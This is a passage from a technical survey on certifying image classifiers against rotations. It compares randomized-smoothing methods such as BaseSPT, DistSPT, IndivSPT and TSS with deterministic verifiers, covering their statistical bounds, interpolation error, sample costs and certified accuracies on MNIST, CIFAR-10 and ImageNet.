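Let A be the label that the base classifier f gives most often to R(x, β) when β is a random angle. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of A, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of every other label. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If p_A is larger than p_B, the smoothed classifier returns A for every picture R(x, γ) with

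|γ| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. To see why the theorem holds, we can colour each angle on a line by the label that f gives to x rotated by that angle. Rotating x by γ before the vote moves the bell curve of random angles by γ and leaves the colours in place. We know how much probability lies on A's colour, but not where on the line that colour is.

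Suppose γ is positive, so that the curve moves to the right. The new curve divided by the old one equals exp(zγ/σ² − γ²/(2σ²)) at the angle z, which increases steadily with z. Label A therefore loses the most if it occupies the left part of the line, up to the angle σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). A rival gains the most if it occupies the far right. After the move, their probabilities are

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ) for A, and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + γ/σ) for the rival.

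A stays ahead as long as the first is larger than the second, and solving for γ gives the radius.

Most implementations set p_B to 1 − p_A, since no other label can have a higher probability than that. The radius then simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 10° and p_A = 0.9, it is 12.8°. In the worst case, a rotation by 5° reduces the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.78, and a rotation by 12.8° reduces it to one half. Setting p_B this way is loose when the votes against A are spread over many labels. If A has a probability of 0.45 and no other label has more than 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, while the simplified formula gives no certificate.

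The theorem uses only the share of votes, not the angles that produced them, so the certified radius has to cover the worst case, in which all the failures lie on one side. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network lie in scattered stretches. If that is true of this network, the worst case is too pessimistic, and the vote is probably stable well beyond the certified radius.

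The formula also covers several parameters at once, with γ as a vector and |γ| as its length. The number of samples doesn't multiply with each added parameter the way the number of pieces does in splitting. The formula only works, though, if combining two transformations adds their parameters. This holds for horizontal and vertical shifts but, as Fischer and colleagues point out, not for rotation together with translation.

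### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute the probability p of A exactly, so the certifier estimates it from n random angles. If k of the n votes go to A, the standard lower limit on p is the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the smallest value left after excluding every p for which A would get k or more votes with probability at most α. The user sets α in advance, usually to 0.001, and the bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α.

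The best possible outcome is that all n votes agree. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ, so the bound is the value at which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). As Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains, no sample of size n can give a higher bound, however robust the picture is. The table shows this best case next to a picture for which 90% of the votes go to A, with α = 0.001 and p_B set to 1 − p_A:

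| Samples | Bound if all agree | Radius | Bound if 90% agree | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.775 | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.867 | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.890 | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.897 | 1.26σ |

The radius grows slowly with the number of samples: going from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles it in the best case. For the other picture, the radius can never exceed 1.28σ, the value for a probability of exactly 0.9, and 1,000 samples are already enough to get 87% of that.

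With a larger σ, a larger radius can be certified from far fewer samples. Certifying ±30° with σ = 10° requires a radius of 3σ, which takes about 5,100 unanimous votes. With σ = 30° the radius only has to be 1σ, and 40 unanimous votes are enough. However, the network must then handle much larger rotations, since a third of the random angles lie outside ±30°. If it fails at many of those, the share of A falls and the radius shrinks again.

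Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound. Only n + 1 vote counts are possible, so the bound's error probability is below α for most values of p. He adds a random number that interpolates between neighbouring counts, which makes the error probability exactly α. The gain is largest when almost all votes agree.

### Abstaining, predicting and certifying

If the lower bound on A's probability doesn't exceed one half, the certifier abstains, because the test can't establish with enough confidence that A is the most probable label. At α = 0.001, A needs at least 66 of 100 votes or 550 of 1,000 to avoid abstention. More samples can make it possible to certify a narrower majority, but if A's true probability is one half or less, the simplified test will almost always abstain, whatever the sample size.

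Picking the most likely label takes far fewer samples than certifying it. Most programs draw a small batch to pick the label and a larger, separate one to bound its probability, so that the same chance results don't both select the label and inflate its count. For example, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 50 samples to pick the label and 1,950 to certify it.

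A prediction from a limited number of votes can still fail to return label A inside the certified range. The theorem guarantees that A remains the most probable label, but near the edge of the range its lead may be very small. In the example with σ = 10° and p_A = 0.9, a rotation by 12° can reduce A's probability to 0.53. A vote over 1,000 angles with the abstention rule above would then usually return no label.

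### What the samples cost

The computing time for one picture is

n × (time to rotate the picture + time to run the network once).

The number of units in the network affects only the last term. A network with twice as much arithmetic takes about twice as long per run, whereas one more undecided ReLU in a MILP can double the search. Smoothing also works with any kind of layer. Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed BEiT-L, an ImageNet vision transformer far larger than the networks in the verification competition.

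In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed randomized smoothing over pixel noise with 100,000 samples per picture. On an Nvidia A100, this took 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet picture. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, it took 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture even with the small network SqueezeNet.

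Rotating the copies can take longer than labelling them. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, all 1,000 copies fitted into a single batch on the graphics card, and rotating the images took most of the time. Their time of 5.43 seconds per ImageNet vote therefore depends heavily on the speed of the rotation code.

Running the method on a large network yields a useful certificate only if the votes agree. With pixel noise, they rarely do unless the network was trained on noisy pictures. Lin and colleagues report that standard smoothing certified 56.5% of ImageNet pictures after such training and 0.4% without it, even at a radius of zero. Random rotations seem to disrupt the votes less, since the networks in the first table had no special training and their votes still largely agreed.

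### The dispute over soundness

Yang and colleagues object that such guarantees are "inherently unsound", with safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving in mind. Even if 1,000 votes agree, the base classifier might fail at half of all angles and the sample might have missed them all.

However, the chance of that particular accident is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the user can make the total chance of error, α, as small as needed with relatively few extra samples. For ±30° with σ = 30°, 40 unanimous votes are enough for an α of one in a thousand, 80 for one in a million, and 120 for one in a billion. The same holds approximately when the votes are not unanimous. According to Voráček, the width of the confidence interval is proportional to the square root of log(1/α)/n, so tripling the number of samples n keeps the width the same when α falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

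At the usual setting of α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 pictures may get a bound that is too high. A system that certified 30 camera pictures per second could produce about a hundred such bounds an hour, but with α at one in a billion it would produce fewer than one in 9,000 hours. Fischer and colleagues set α to 0.01 for the vote over angles, so these errors are a stronger objection to their published percentages than to the method.

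The error probability also depends on drawing fresh random angles for every picture. If attackers knew the angles beforehand, they could search for a picture on which those angles give a misleading result. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the network but not the random angles, an assumption that deterministic certificates don't need.

More samples reduce the sampling error but not the error that arises because digital rotations do not compose exactly. The latter is a stronger objection to plain smoothing over angles than the chance of error from sampling, which the user can set to one in a billion.

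### Certifying with fewer samples

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups reduced the number of samples that randomized smoothing needs. They tested their methods on pixel noise and, in one case, on text edits, but not on rotations.

Voráček has the best result that keeps the guarantee for every picture. Drawing a fixed 100,000 samples is wasteful if the first few hundred already settle whether a picture is robust at the required radius. But the certifier cannot compute an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound after each vote and stop once it settles the question, because every check adds another chance of error. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues allowed four checks, at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples, and gave each a quarter of α.

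Voráček's method lets the certifier check the result after every vote by treating the votes as a betting game. For each candidate probability p of a vote for A, the game pays 1/p times the stake for a correct bet on A and 1/(1 − p) times the stake for a correct bet against A. A gambler starts with one coin and divides the money between the two bets according to the votes so far. If p is the true probability, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α coins. So if the gambler reaches 1/α coins, the certifier can reject p. Sampling stops once all the remaining candidates lie on one side of the probability needed for the required radius.

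On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.001, the betting method took an average of 531 samples to decide a radius of 0.5, measured as the Euclidean length of the pixel change, and 2,130 for a radius of 2. The four-look method took 1,976 and 4,623. Lin and colleagues later found that the betting method reduced the time per picture, compared with standard smoothing, from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of standard smoothing's at every radius.

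The betting game should work for rotation too, because it assumes only independent votes with a constant probability, which random angles provide. For ±30° with σ = 30°, it would stop after 55 unanimous votes, compared with 40 for a fixed sample, but the certifier wouldn't have to choose the sample size beforehand. The method helps less with finding the radius itself. Narrowing the probability to an interval of width 0.01 still took about 200,000 samples.

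A simpler option is to take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, find that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. In the table above, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 shrinks the radius by 12% when 90% of the votes agree, but by 35% when all of them do. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the analysis to models that answer questions about pictures. A second model groups answers with the same meaning so that the certifier can count them as votes.

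Other methods replace most of the runs with a prediction of the vote. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta trained a second network to predict the vote counts. They use its predictions only for the radius and still find the label by voting. In *RRISE* (2026), Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues also take the label from the second network, so one run replaces 10,000. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of pictures and subtract a safety margin from every later prediction. Certified accuracy was at most 0.84 percentage points below that of standard smoothing. The savings exceeded the work of preparing the second network after 50,000 to 100,000 pictures.

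That comparison allowed an error chance of 25% for both methods, far above the usual 0.1%. The guarantee of Park and colleagues also holds on average over pictures. Their formula for the margin requires at least 999 calibration pictures for an error chance of one in a thousand and about a million for one in a million. With ordinary voting, the same reduction in error chance only doubles the number of samples.

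Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures, without training a second network, and then set a threshold for the base classifier's score on a single noisy copy. They set it high enough that the test approves a changed label in at most 5% of cases, averaged over future pictures. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the method certified and correctly classified 48.5% of pictures, compared with 56.1% for standard smoothing. It needed 51 runs, 50 of them for the label, instead of 2,000. At a radius of 0.5 the gap was wider, with 28.0% compared with 47.6%. The errors may concentrate in rare classes, where their rate can exceed 5%.

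The method of Lin and colleagues approximates the network near each picture by a linear function and samples from a distribution derived from this approximation. It took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet, but its certificates look doubtful. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, it certified 85.4% of pictures at a radius of zero, which only requires that the correct label win a majority of the votes. Standard smoothing, which counted 100,000 real votes per picture, could confirm such a majority for only 8.4%. If both figures describe the same network, the method certified about three quarters of the pictures without a real majority.

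## How smoothing deals with interpolation error

The theorem behind smoothing over angles holds only if two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of the angles. Rotating a digital picture by 10° and then back breaks this rule. In the five-by-five picture with a white middle row, the pixel at the right-hand end of that row starts at 1. Rotating the picture by 10° lowers the pixel to 0.65. Rotating the result by −10° should restore it to 1 but gives 0.54, because the second rotation again averages the pixel with darker neighbours.

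Fischer and colleagues call the difference the interpolation error:

error(β, γ) = R(R(x, γ), β) − R(x, γ + β).

The formula compares turning the picture by γ and then by β with turning it once by γ + β. In the example, γ is 10° and β is −10°, so the single turn leaves the original unchanged. The error is −0.46 at the end of the bar, and its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) over all 25 pixels is about 0.91.

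The proof of the theorem assumes that the network's label for each rotation angle is fixed, so an attacker's rotation only shifts the bell curve of random angles. But if the attacker has already rotated a digital picture, the smoothed classifier votes on copies that have been rotated twice, while the proof uses the labels of copies rotated once by the same total angle. If the network labels the two kinds of copy differently, the certified radius may be wrong.

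### BaseSPT leaves the error out

BaseSPT, the simplest of the three methods of Fischer and colleagues, applies the radius formula as if rotations composed exactly. It runs the network once per random angle, or 1,000 times in their main experiment. They call its guarantee heuristic and do not count its radii as certificates.

They also measured how often these radii are wrong. For 30 images from each dataset, they computed the radius from 2,000 random angles, rotated the image by further random angles within that radius, and checked whether the vote changed. It changed for none of the images from MNIST or a dataset of German traffic signs, one from ImageNet, and 14 from CIFAR-10. Random search can miss angles that change the vote, so the true counts may be higher.

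A second test shows that interpolation was the cause. Fischer and colleagues blacked out everything outside a central circle in each image and retrained the networks on the masked images, which left 10 wrong radii on CIFAR-10. No wrong radii remained when they also replaced each double rotation with a single rotation by the total angle, which requires knowing the attacker's angle.

### DistSPT adds a vote over pixel noise

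DistSPT makes the classifier insensitive to the interpolation error. Suppose the error's length is at most some number E, and the inner classifier keeps its label whenever a picture changes by at most E. Then a picture gets the same label whether it is rotated twice or once, so the colours stay fixed and the theorem applies again.

Ordinary randomized smoothing over pixel noise provides such an inner classifier. For each random angle, DistSPT rotates the picture and adds random noise to many copies of it, and the network labels each copy. If the majority label has a certified noise radius of at least E, it counts as the vote for that angle. Otherwise the angle counts as a wrong answer. DistSPT then uses the votes from all the angles to calculate the certified range of rotation.

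Nobody can prove cheaply that E holds for every random angle, so Fischer and colleagues allow a small share of exceptions. If the inner classifier may fail on a share ρ of the inputs, the certified radius becomes

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)).

They use ρ = 0.003, allowing 0.001 for angles at which the error exceeds E and 0.002 for mistakes in the inner vote. This reduces the radius only slightly, for example from 1.28σ to 1.26σ when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1.

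The method works only if E is small, and for raw pictures it is far too large. Fischer and colleagues therefore apply the circular mask and blur every picture before passing it to the network. The mask helps because a rotation pushes the corners out of the frame, and turning the picture back cannot recover them. The blur helps because most of the interpolation error is fine detail. The table gives the largest error length they found with each combination.

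| Dataset | Mask and blur | Blur only | Mask only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.47 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 6.08 | 2.66 | 18.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 70.66 | 9.25 | 75.69 |

The mask makes no difference on MNIST, where the corners of the images are already black. On ImageNet, masking and blurring together reduce the interpolation error by a factor of more than 80. The guarantee remains valid as long as both steps precede every prediction, but it then covers a classifier that receives only a blurred disc from the middle of each image.

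Fischer and colleagues set E about one and a half times as high as the largest error they had seen on training pictures. This choice largely determines how many noisy copies the inner vote needs. On CIFAR-10, E is 0.77 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the inner radius must be 3.08 standard deviations. At an error chance of 0.002, that takes about 6,000 unanimous votes. The corresponding minimum is 184 votes on MNIST and 755 on ImageNet. Every random angle needs its own inner vote, so the two sample sizes multiply:

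| Dataset | E | Random angles | Noisy copies per angle | Runs of the network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.55 | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 96 |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 86 |

A system that uses DistSPT as its classifier has this overhead for every prediction, since the inner votes are part of how it chooses a label.

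The best-known result is a certified accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to ±30° on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. However, the 73% counts every picture that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with some certified radius, however small. The table shows how these radii are distributed. Their upper limit is 30° on all datasets except MNIST.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network alone | Correct with some radius | Radius reached by 75% of these | Radius reached by 50% | Radius reached by 25% |
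|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 38° | 45° | 54° |
| CIFAR-10, 200 angles | 72% | 56% | 7° | 25° | 30° |
| Restricted ImageNet | 84% | 73% | 12° | 30° | 30° |
| ImageNet | 32% | 23% | 2° | 16° | 26° |

On Restricted ImageNet, at least half but fewer than three quarters of the counted pictures have certificates that cover the full 30°. Under the stricter definition, which counts only these pictures, certified accuracy is therefore between 37% and 55%. On the full ImageNet, it is below 6%.

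The other qualification is that E was only estimated on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used interval arithmetic to bound the error over all the attacker's angles. This took too much computation on ImageNet, so they used the largest error over ten random angles instead. As they acknowledge, the ImageNet certificates formally hold only against an attacker who picks the angle at random. They report that the full method gives similar values of E, which suggests, but does not prove, that the certificates would often hold against a deliberate attacker too.

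Even where the bound covers all angles, the guarantee applies only to a picture drawn at random from the same source as the pictures used to check E. Fischer and colleagues used 1,000 pictures and 8,000 random angles to establish, with 99.9% confidence, that the error bound holds for such a picture with a probability of at least 99%. An unusual picture, such as one with much more fine detail than the training pictures, can have a larger error, which invalidates its certificate.

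The results are also sensitive to the size of E. Bicubic interpolation uses a larger neighbourhood of pixels than bilinear, and the largest error on ImageNet doubles to 1.84. DistSPT certified 68% of Restricted ImageNet pictures with E set to exactly 1.84, but none with the usual safety margin, which raises E to 2.76. This is presumably because 4,000 noisy copies were too few to prove such a large inner radius, even if all the votes agreed.

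### Certifying the picture that arrives

DistSPT and the deterministic methods compute their certificates from the original picture. A camera system in use receives only the picture x′, which may already be rotated. This makes no difference for pixel noise, because if the label is constant for every picture within a distance ε of x′, and the attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the original has the same label as x′.

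Fischer and colleagues point out that this argument fails for rotation. A verifier can prove that x′ keeps its label under every rotation of up to 30°, but none of those rotations restores the original exactly, just as the bar's white end is not restored. The certificate for x′ therefore does not cover the original.

The objection applies to VeriVis and DeepG, which Fischer and colleagues discuss, and also to Semantify-NN, the piecewise linear bounds of Batten and colleagues, the Fast Geometric Verifier and Super-DeepG. All of them start from a given picture and bound its rotations. Their proofs are correct, but they are suited to testing before deployment, when the developer has the unrotated pictures. If DeepG certifies 86 of 100 test digits, a similar share of new digits from the same source should be robust to rotation, but a user cannot tell from this whether the digit on the screen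 is one of them.

How much this matters depends on the use. Certified accuracy on test pictures is the relevant number for approving a network before deployment, but it is not enough for a system that should raise an alarm whenever a label might be due to rotation. Both kinds of certificate also describe a physical tilt only approximately, because a tilted camera records the tilted scene directly, without software rotating an upright digital picture first.

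IndivSPT, the third method, gives a guarantee for the received picture, x′. The original and the rotation angle are unknown, so the method bounds the interpolation error over all originals that could have produced x′.

Suppose a pixel of the received picture has the value 0.9, and at some candidate angle it got 60% of its weight from one original pixel p and 40% from three others. Those three have values between 0 and 1, so they contributed between 0 and 0.4. That leaves between 0.5 and 0.9 for 0.6 · p, so p is between 0.83 and 1.5, though no pixel can exceed 1. Each original pixel contributed to several received pixels, and each of them gives limits on its value in the same way. IndivSPT keeps only the values that satisfy all the limits, then repeats the calculation with the narrower limits in place of 0 and 1, ten times in the experiments.

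The angle is unknown too, so the method divides the attacker's range of angles into pieces and uses the whole interval of possible weights for each. For some pieces, the limits on a pixel contradict each other. The received picture cannot have come from an angle in such a piece, so the method drops it.

Given limits on every pixel of the original, interval arithmetic can bound the difference between x′ rotated by β and any possible original rotated by β plus the attacker's angle. If this difference is at most E for nearly all random β, the labels of x′ across rotation angles match those of the original, shifted by the attacker's angle. By the theorem, if the vote around x′ has a certified radius of at least 10° and the attacker turned the picture by at most 10°, the original has the same label.

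Fischer and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST digits, rotating each by up to 10° either way and using whichever of 100 random angles was worst for the unsmoothed network. The smoothed classifier labelled 98% of the rotated digits correctly. For 76% of those, or about 74% of all the rotated digits, IndivSPT certified that the original had the same label. Each certificate required 400,000 runs of the network (200 noisy copies at each of 2,000 random angles), which took 45 seconds. Computing the possible originals and the error took one more second.

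The method fails on larger images. On ImageNet, the limits on the original pixels are so wide that the error bound is around 40, whereas Fischer and colleagues consider at most 2 manageable. This may be fixable. They found that the reconstructed limits, viewed as an image, are perfectly recognizable to a human, so most of the information about the original survives the rotation. Better limits for the remaining pixels would directly improve the certificate.

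| Method | What it guarantees | Largest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BaseSPT | Nothing formally; radii are often right | ImageNet |
| DistSPT | The label of a typical original is stable over the certified range | CIFAR-10; ImageNet against random angles |
| IndivSPT | The received picture and its original have the same label | MNIST |

### TSS covers the range with noise certificates

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) avoids double rotations. For changes that compose, such as brightness, it smooths over the parameter of the change. For rotation, its smoothed classifier votes only over pixel noise rather than random angles, and the method uses this classifier to certify copies of the original image rotated by fixed angles.

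They choose N evenly spaced angles θ_1, …, θ_N in the rotation range, rotate the original to each, and compute how much pixel noise the vote withstands there. If the certified noise radius around every copy is large enough to reach past the halfway point to the next copy, every rotated picture in between lies inside one of these radii. Written out, the condition is

max over θ of min over i of ‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ_i)‖ < min over i of (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A,i) − Φ⁻¹(p_B,i)).

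The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and σ is now the standard deviation of the pixel noise. The left-hand side is the largest distance from any rotated picture to its nearest copy. The right-hand side is the smallest noise radius among the copies, all of which must get the correct label. Each picture in this formula is rotated only once, so the proof does not need rotations to compose.

TSS thus divides the range of angles as the deterministic methods do, but it uses a noise certificate for each piece instead of pixel bounds and a network check. The pieces are narrow; for ±10° on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles spaced 0.036° apart.

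**Bounding the distance.** The left-hand side covers infinitely many angles, so bounding it requires a Lipschitz constant, as DeepG's shift does. Here the constant limits how fast the squared distance to a copy can change with the angle. It is a sum over all pixels, and each pixel's contribution grows with its distance from the centre and the contrast along its path. TSS also blacks out everything outside a central circle, so that no pixel suddenly turns black when rotation moves it out of the frame.

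A sum over thousands of pixels is large, and a direct use of it would require a huge number of angles, each with its own vote. Li and colleagues avoid this with a method they call stratified sampling. Between every two neighbouring angles they place n finer angles, at which they only rotate the picture and measure its distance to the two copies. If the squared distances at two neighbouring fine angles are D_1 and D_2, the angles are h apart and the Lipschitz constant is L, the squared distance anywhere between them is at most

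(D_1 + D_2)/2 + L · h/2.

Their formula for rotation allows L · h, which is looser but also safe. The program never runs the network on the fine angles. With 556 angles and 2,000 finer ones in each gap, it rotated the picture about 1.1 million times in 22.5 seconds. The result depends only on the picture, so users can store it and reuse it for any network.

The next table shows why the fine angles are worth the time they take. It covers CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10° combined with brightness changes of up to 10%.

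| Angles | Finer angles per gap | Average bound on the distance | Seconds to compute it | Certified, noise 0.05 | Certified, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.5 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 2.0 | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.9 | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.3 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

The rotated copies are the same in the first two rows, so the true distance is the same too, and more than half of the bound of 0.131 is slack. Removing that slack also saves time overall. With noise of 0.05, average certification time fell from 490 seconds to 62, because a smaller distance requires a smaller noise radius and therefore fewer votes. More noise can make up for a loose bound, but only up to a point, and it lowers the network's accuracy.

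TSS uses progressive sampling to reduce the number of noisy copies it runs through the network. At each angle, it draws up to 10,000 copies in batches and computes the lower confidence limit on the noise radius after each batch. When this limit exceeds the required distance, TSS moves on to the next angle. If the limit is still too low after 10,000 copies, TSS stops without certifying the image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image at all 556 angles takes at least 142,000 runs of the network, with one batch of 256 copies per angle, and could take up to 5.6 million.

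Li and colleagues set the total chance of error for this procedure to 0.1% and divide it among the angles, but the algorithm as printed does not divide each angle's share among the repeated checks at that angle, each of which adds a chance of error. With batches of 128 copies on ImageNet, there can be 79 checks per angle, so the proof guarantees only that the total chance of error is at most about 8%. The real figure is probably much lower, since most pictures that pass do so early and successive checks share most of their samples. Dividing each angle's share among its checks, or using Voráček's betting method, would fix this but require somewhat more samples.

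Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset on one Nvidia T4 graphics card. The attacks sampled random angles and then improved them step by step.

| Dataset and rotation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ±50° | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 11.0% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 53 |
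| CIFAR-10 ±30° | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 21.4% | 141 |
| ImageNet ±30° | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 2,358 |

The 30.4% on ImageNet holds against every angle in the range, whereas DistSPT's ImageNet results hold only against random angles. Certification took about 39 minutes per picture, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at every sampled angle. For DistSPT at ±30°, Li and colleagues quote 22% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet. The 16% comes from a different table than the radii above, which imply less than 6%. The two methods used different networks and training, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of the certification methods.

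On the two smaller datasets, few pictures are undecided, meaning that they withstood the attacks but were not certified. On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% of pictures and 37.8% withstood the attacks, so 7.4% are undecided.

On ImageNet, smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 46.2%. Under attack, the networks with and without smoothing label about the same share of pictures correctly, 37.8% and 37.0%, so smoothing adds a guarantee but hardly any measured robustness to rotation. The loss of ordinary accuracy comes from the pixel noise. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 raises ordinary accuracy to 55.6%, but it shrinks the noise radii and lowers certified accuracy to 9.8%. Increasing it from 0.5 to 1 lowers both ordinary and certified accuracy, to 32.2% and 20.0%.

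Certified accuracy falls slowly as the range of angles widens. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for ±30° still has a certified accuracy of 48.2% at ±50° and 37.4% at ±60°. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% to the ImageNet rotation lowers certified accuracy from 30.4% to 26.8% and takes only 5% more time. Deterministic methods that split every parameter's range would have to split the brightness range too, which multiplies the number of pieces. TSS avoids this because brightness changes compose exactly, so it can cover them by adding a random brightness change to each vote. This would not work for a second parameter that involves interpolation, such as scaling, where the sampled angles would presumably have to become a two-dimensional grid.

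TSS also certifies the original picture, so the objection about received pictures applies to it. Fischer and colleagues raise this objection against an early version, saying that access to the unrotated picture is not feasible in practice. Li and colleagues reply that the two methods are not comparable because IndivSPT has a different goal. Both groups are right about their own use, but TSS has an advantage in deployment because its classifier needs only one layer of votes and no random angles to label a received picture, whereas DistSPT and IndivSPT need the nested votes for every label.

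### Later smoothing methods

*GSmooth* (2022) trains a second neural network, the surrogate, to reproduce what the transformation does to a picture, and proves a certified range for the surrogate. This makes smoothing applicable to transformations for which two applications in a row have no simple formula, including rotation with interpolation. The reported gains are largest for complex transformations such as zoom blur and pixelation. Because the proof is about the surrogate, its value for a real rotation depends on how closely the surrogate reproduces that rotation. The surrogate's approximation error replaces the interpolation error and still has to be bounded.

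Other work has improved smoothing only for changes that compose, meaning that two applications equal a single one with another parameter. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) derives certificates numerically for any such change. On ImageNet, it certified 46% of pictures for shifts of up to 56 pixels combined with brightness changes of up to 0.2, compared with 2% for TSS. It took 1,000 samples per picture. Rotation with bilinear interpolation does not compose in this way, and the paper's ImageNet results do not include it.

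## Tightness, running time and scale compared

Both families fail to certify some images that are robust, but for different reasons. A deterministic verifier checks a larger set of images than rotation can produce, usually on a simplified version of the network. Smoothing over angles estimates each class's share of the votes from a sample, applies a theorem that uses only those shares, and must leave a margin for interpolation error.

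### Where certificates get lost

The MNIST test with rotations of ±30° can separate the two deterministic causes. Super-DeepG certified all 98 correctly classified images with pieces of 1°, so any failures with wider pieces come from slack in the method. With pieces of 6°, DeepG's lines and bound propagation fail to certify 12 of these images, and the exact check of Batten and colleagues with single lines fails on 9. Simplifying the network therefore explains at most three of the 12 failures. The other nine come from the enlarged set of images, unless the solver ran out of time on some of them.

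Batten and colleagues prefer tighter linear bounds to splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces, because each piece needs its own call to the verifier, which can be "hugely time consuming". These calls are slow with a MILP solver, but in Super-DeepG's test each 1° piece took only about 7 milliseconds, including the pixel bounds.

A small calculation shows the size of each loss in smoothing. Suppose a certifier draws 50 random angles with σ = 30°, and 48 votes go to the correct label. The chance of error is 1% and the allowance ρ is 0.003, as in the DistSPT experiments of Fischer and colleagues. Suppose also that the network actually fails on 4% of the random angles, those beyond 61.6° on either side.

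| What the certifier uses | Range over which the label is stable |
|---|---|
| The angles at which the network fails | ±61.6° |
| The exact vote share of 96% | ±52.5° |
| 48 votes out of 50 | ±30.1° |
| 48 votes out of 50, with the allowance ρ | ±29.7° |

The small sample causes most of the loss, which more computing can reduce. With 960 votes out of 1,000, the last row would rise to about 47°. Ignoring where the failures lie lowers the certified angle by 9° here, and can lower it far more in other cases. If the failing 4% were spread evenly over all angles in tiny stretches, no rotation would change the vote, but the theorem would still certify only 52.5°.

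The allowance reduces the certified angle by less than half a degree. Interpolation error reduces it more, though indirectly, because every angle whose inner vote over pixel noise is too unstable counts as a failure.

TSS loses certificates much as the deterministic methods do, because it needs the label to be stable under every small pixel change around each rotated copy, most of which do not correspond to any rotation. More noise does not always help. When Li and colleagues raised the noise level from 0.05 to 0.12 for ±30° on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 63.6% to 59.0% and ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 72.2%.

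### The comparison in the TSS paper

Li and colleagues compared TSS with the certifiers available in 2021. These are their certified accuracies for rotation:

| Dataset and range | TSS | DeepG | Intervals | Semantify-NN | DistSPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ±50° | 97.4% | at most 85.8% | at most 6.0% | at most 92.5% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 20.2% | – | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | at most 49.4% | 22% |
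| ImageNet ±30° | 30.4% | – | – | – | 16%, random angles only |

The MNIST figures for DeepG and intervals come from tests at ±30°, and the share of images certified at ±50° cannot be higher. DeepG was too slow and needed too much memory to run on ImageNet. VeriVis is missing because it cannot handle rotation with bilinear interpolation.

TSS took between 20 seconds per image on MNIST and 39 minutes per image on ImageNet. Li and colleagues chose settings for DeepG that used roughly 1,000 seconds per image, so this comparison does not show how fast DeepG could have been.

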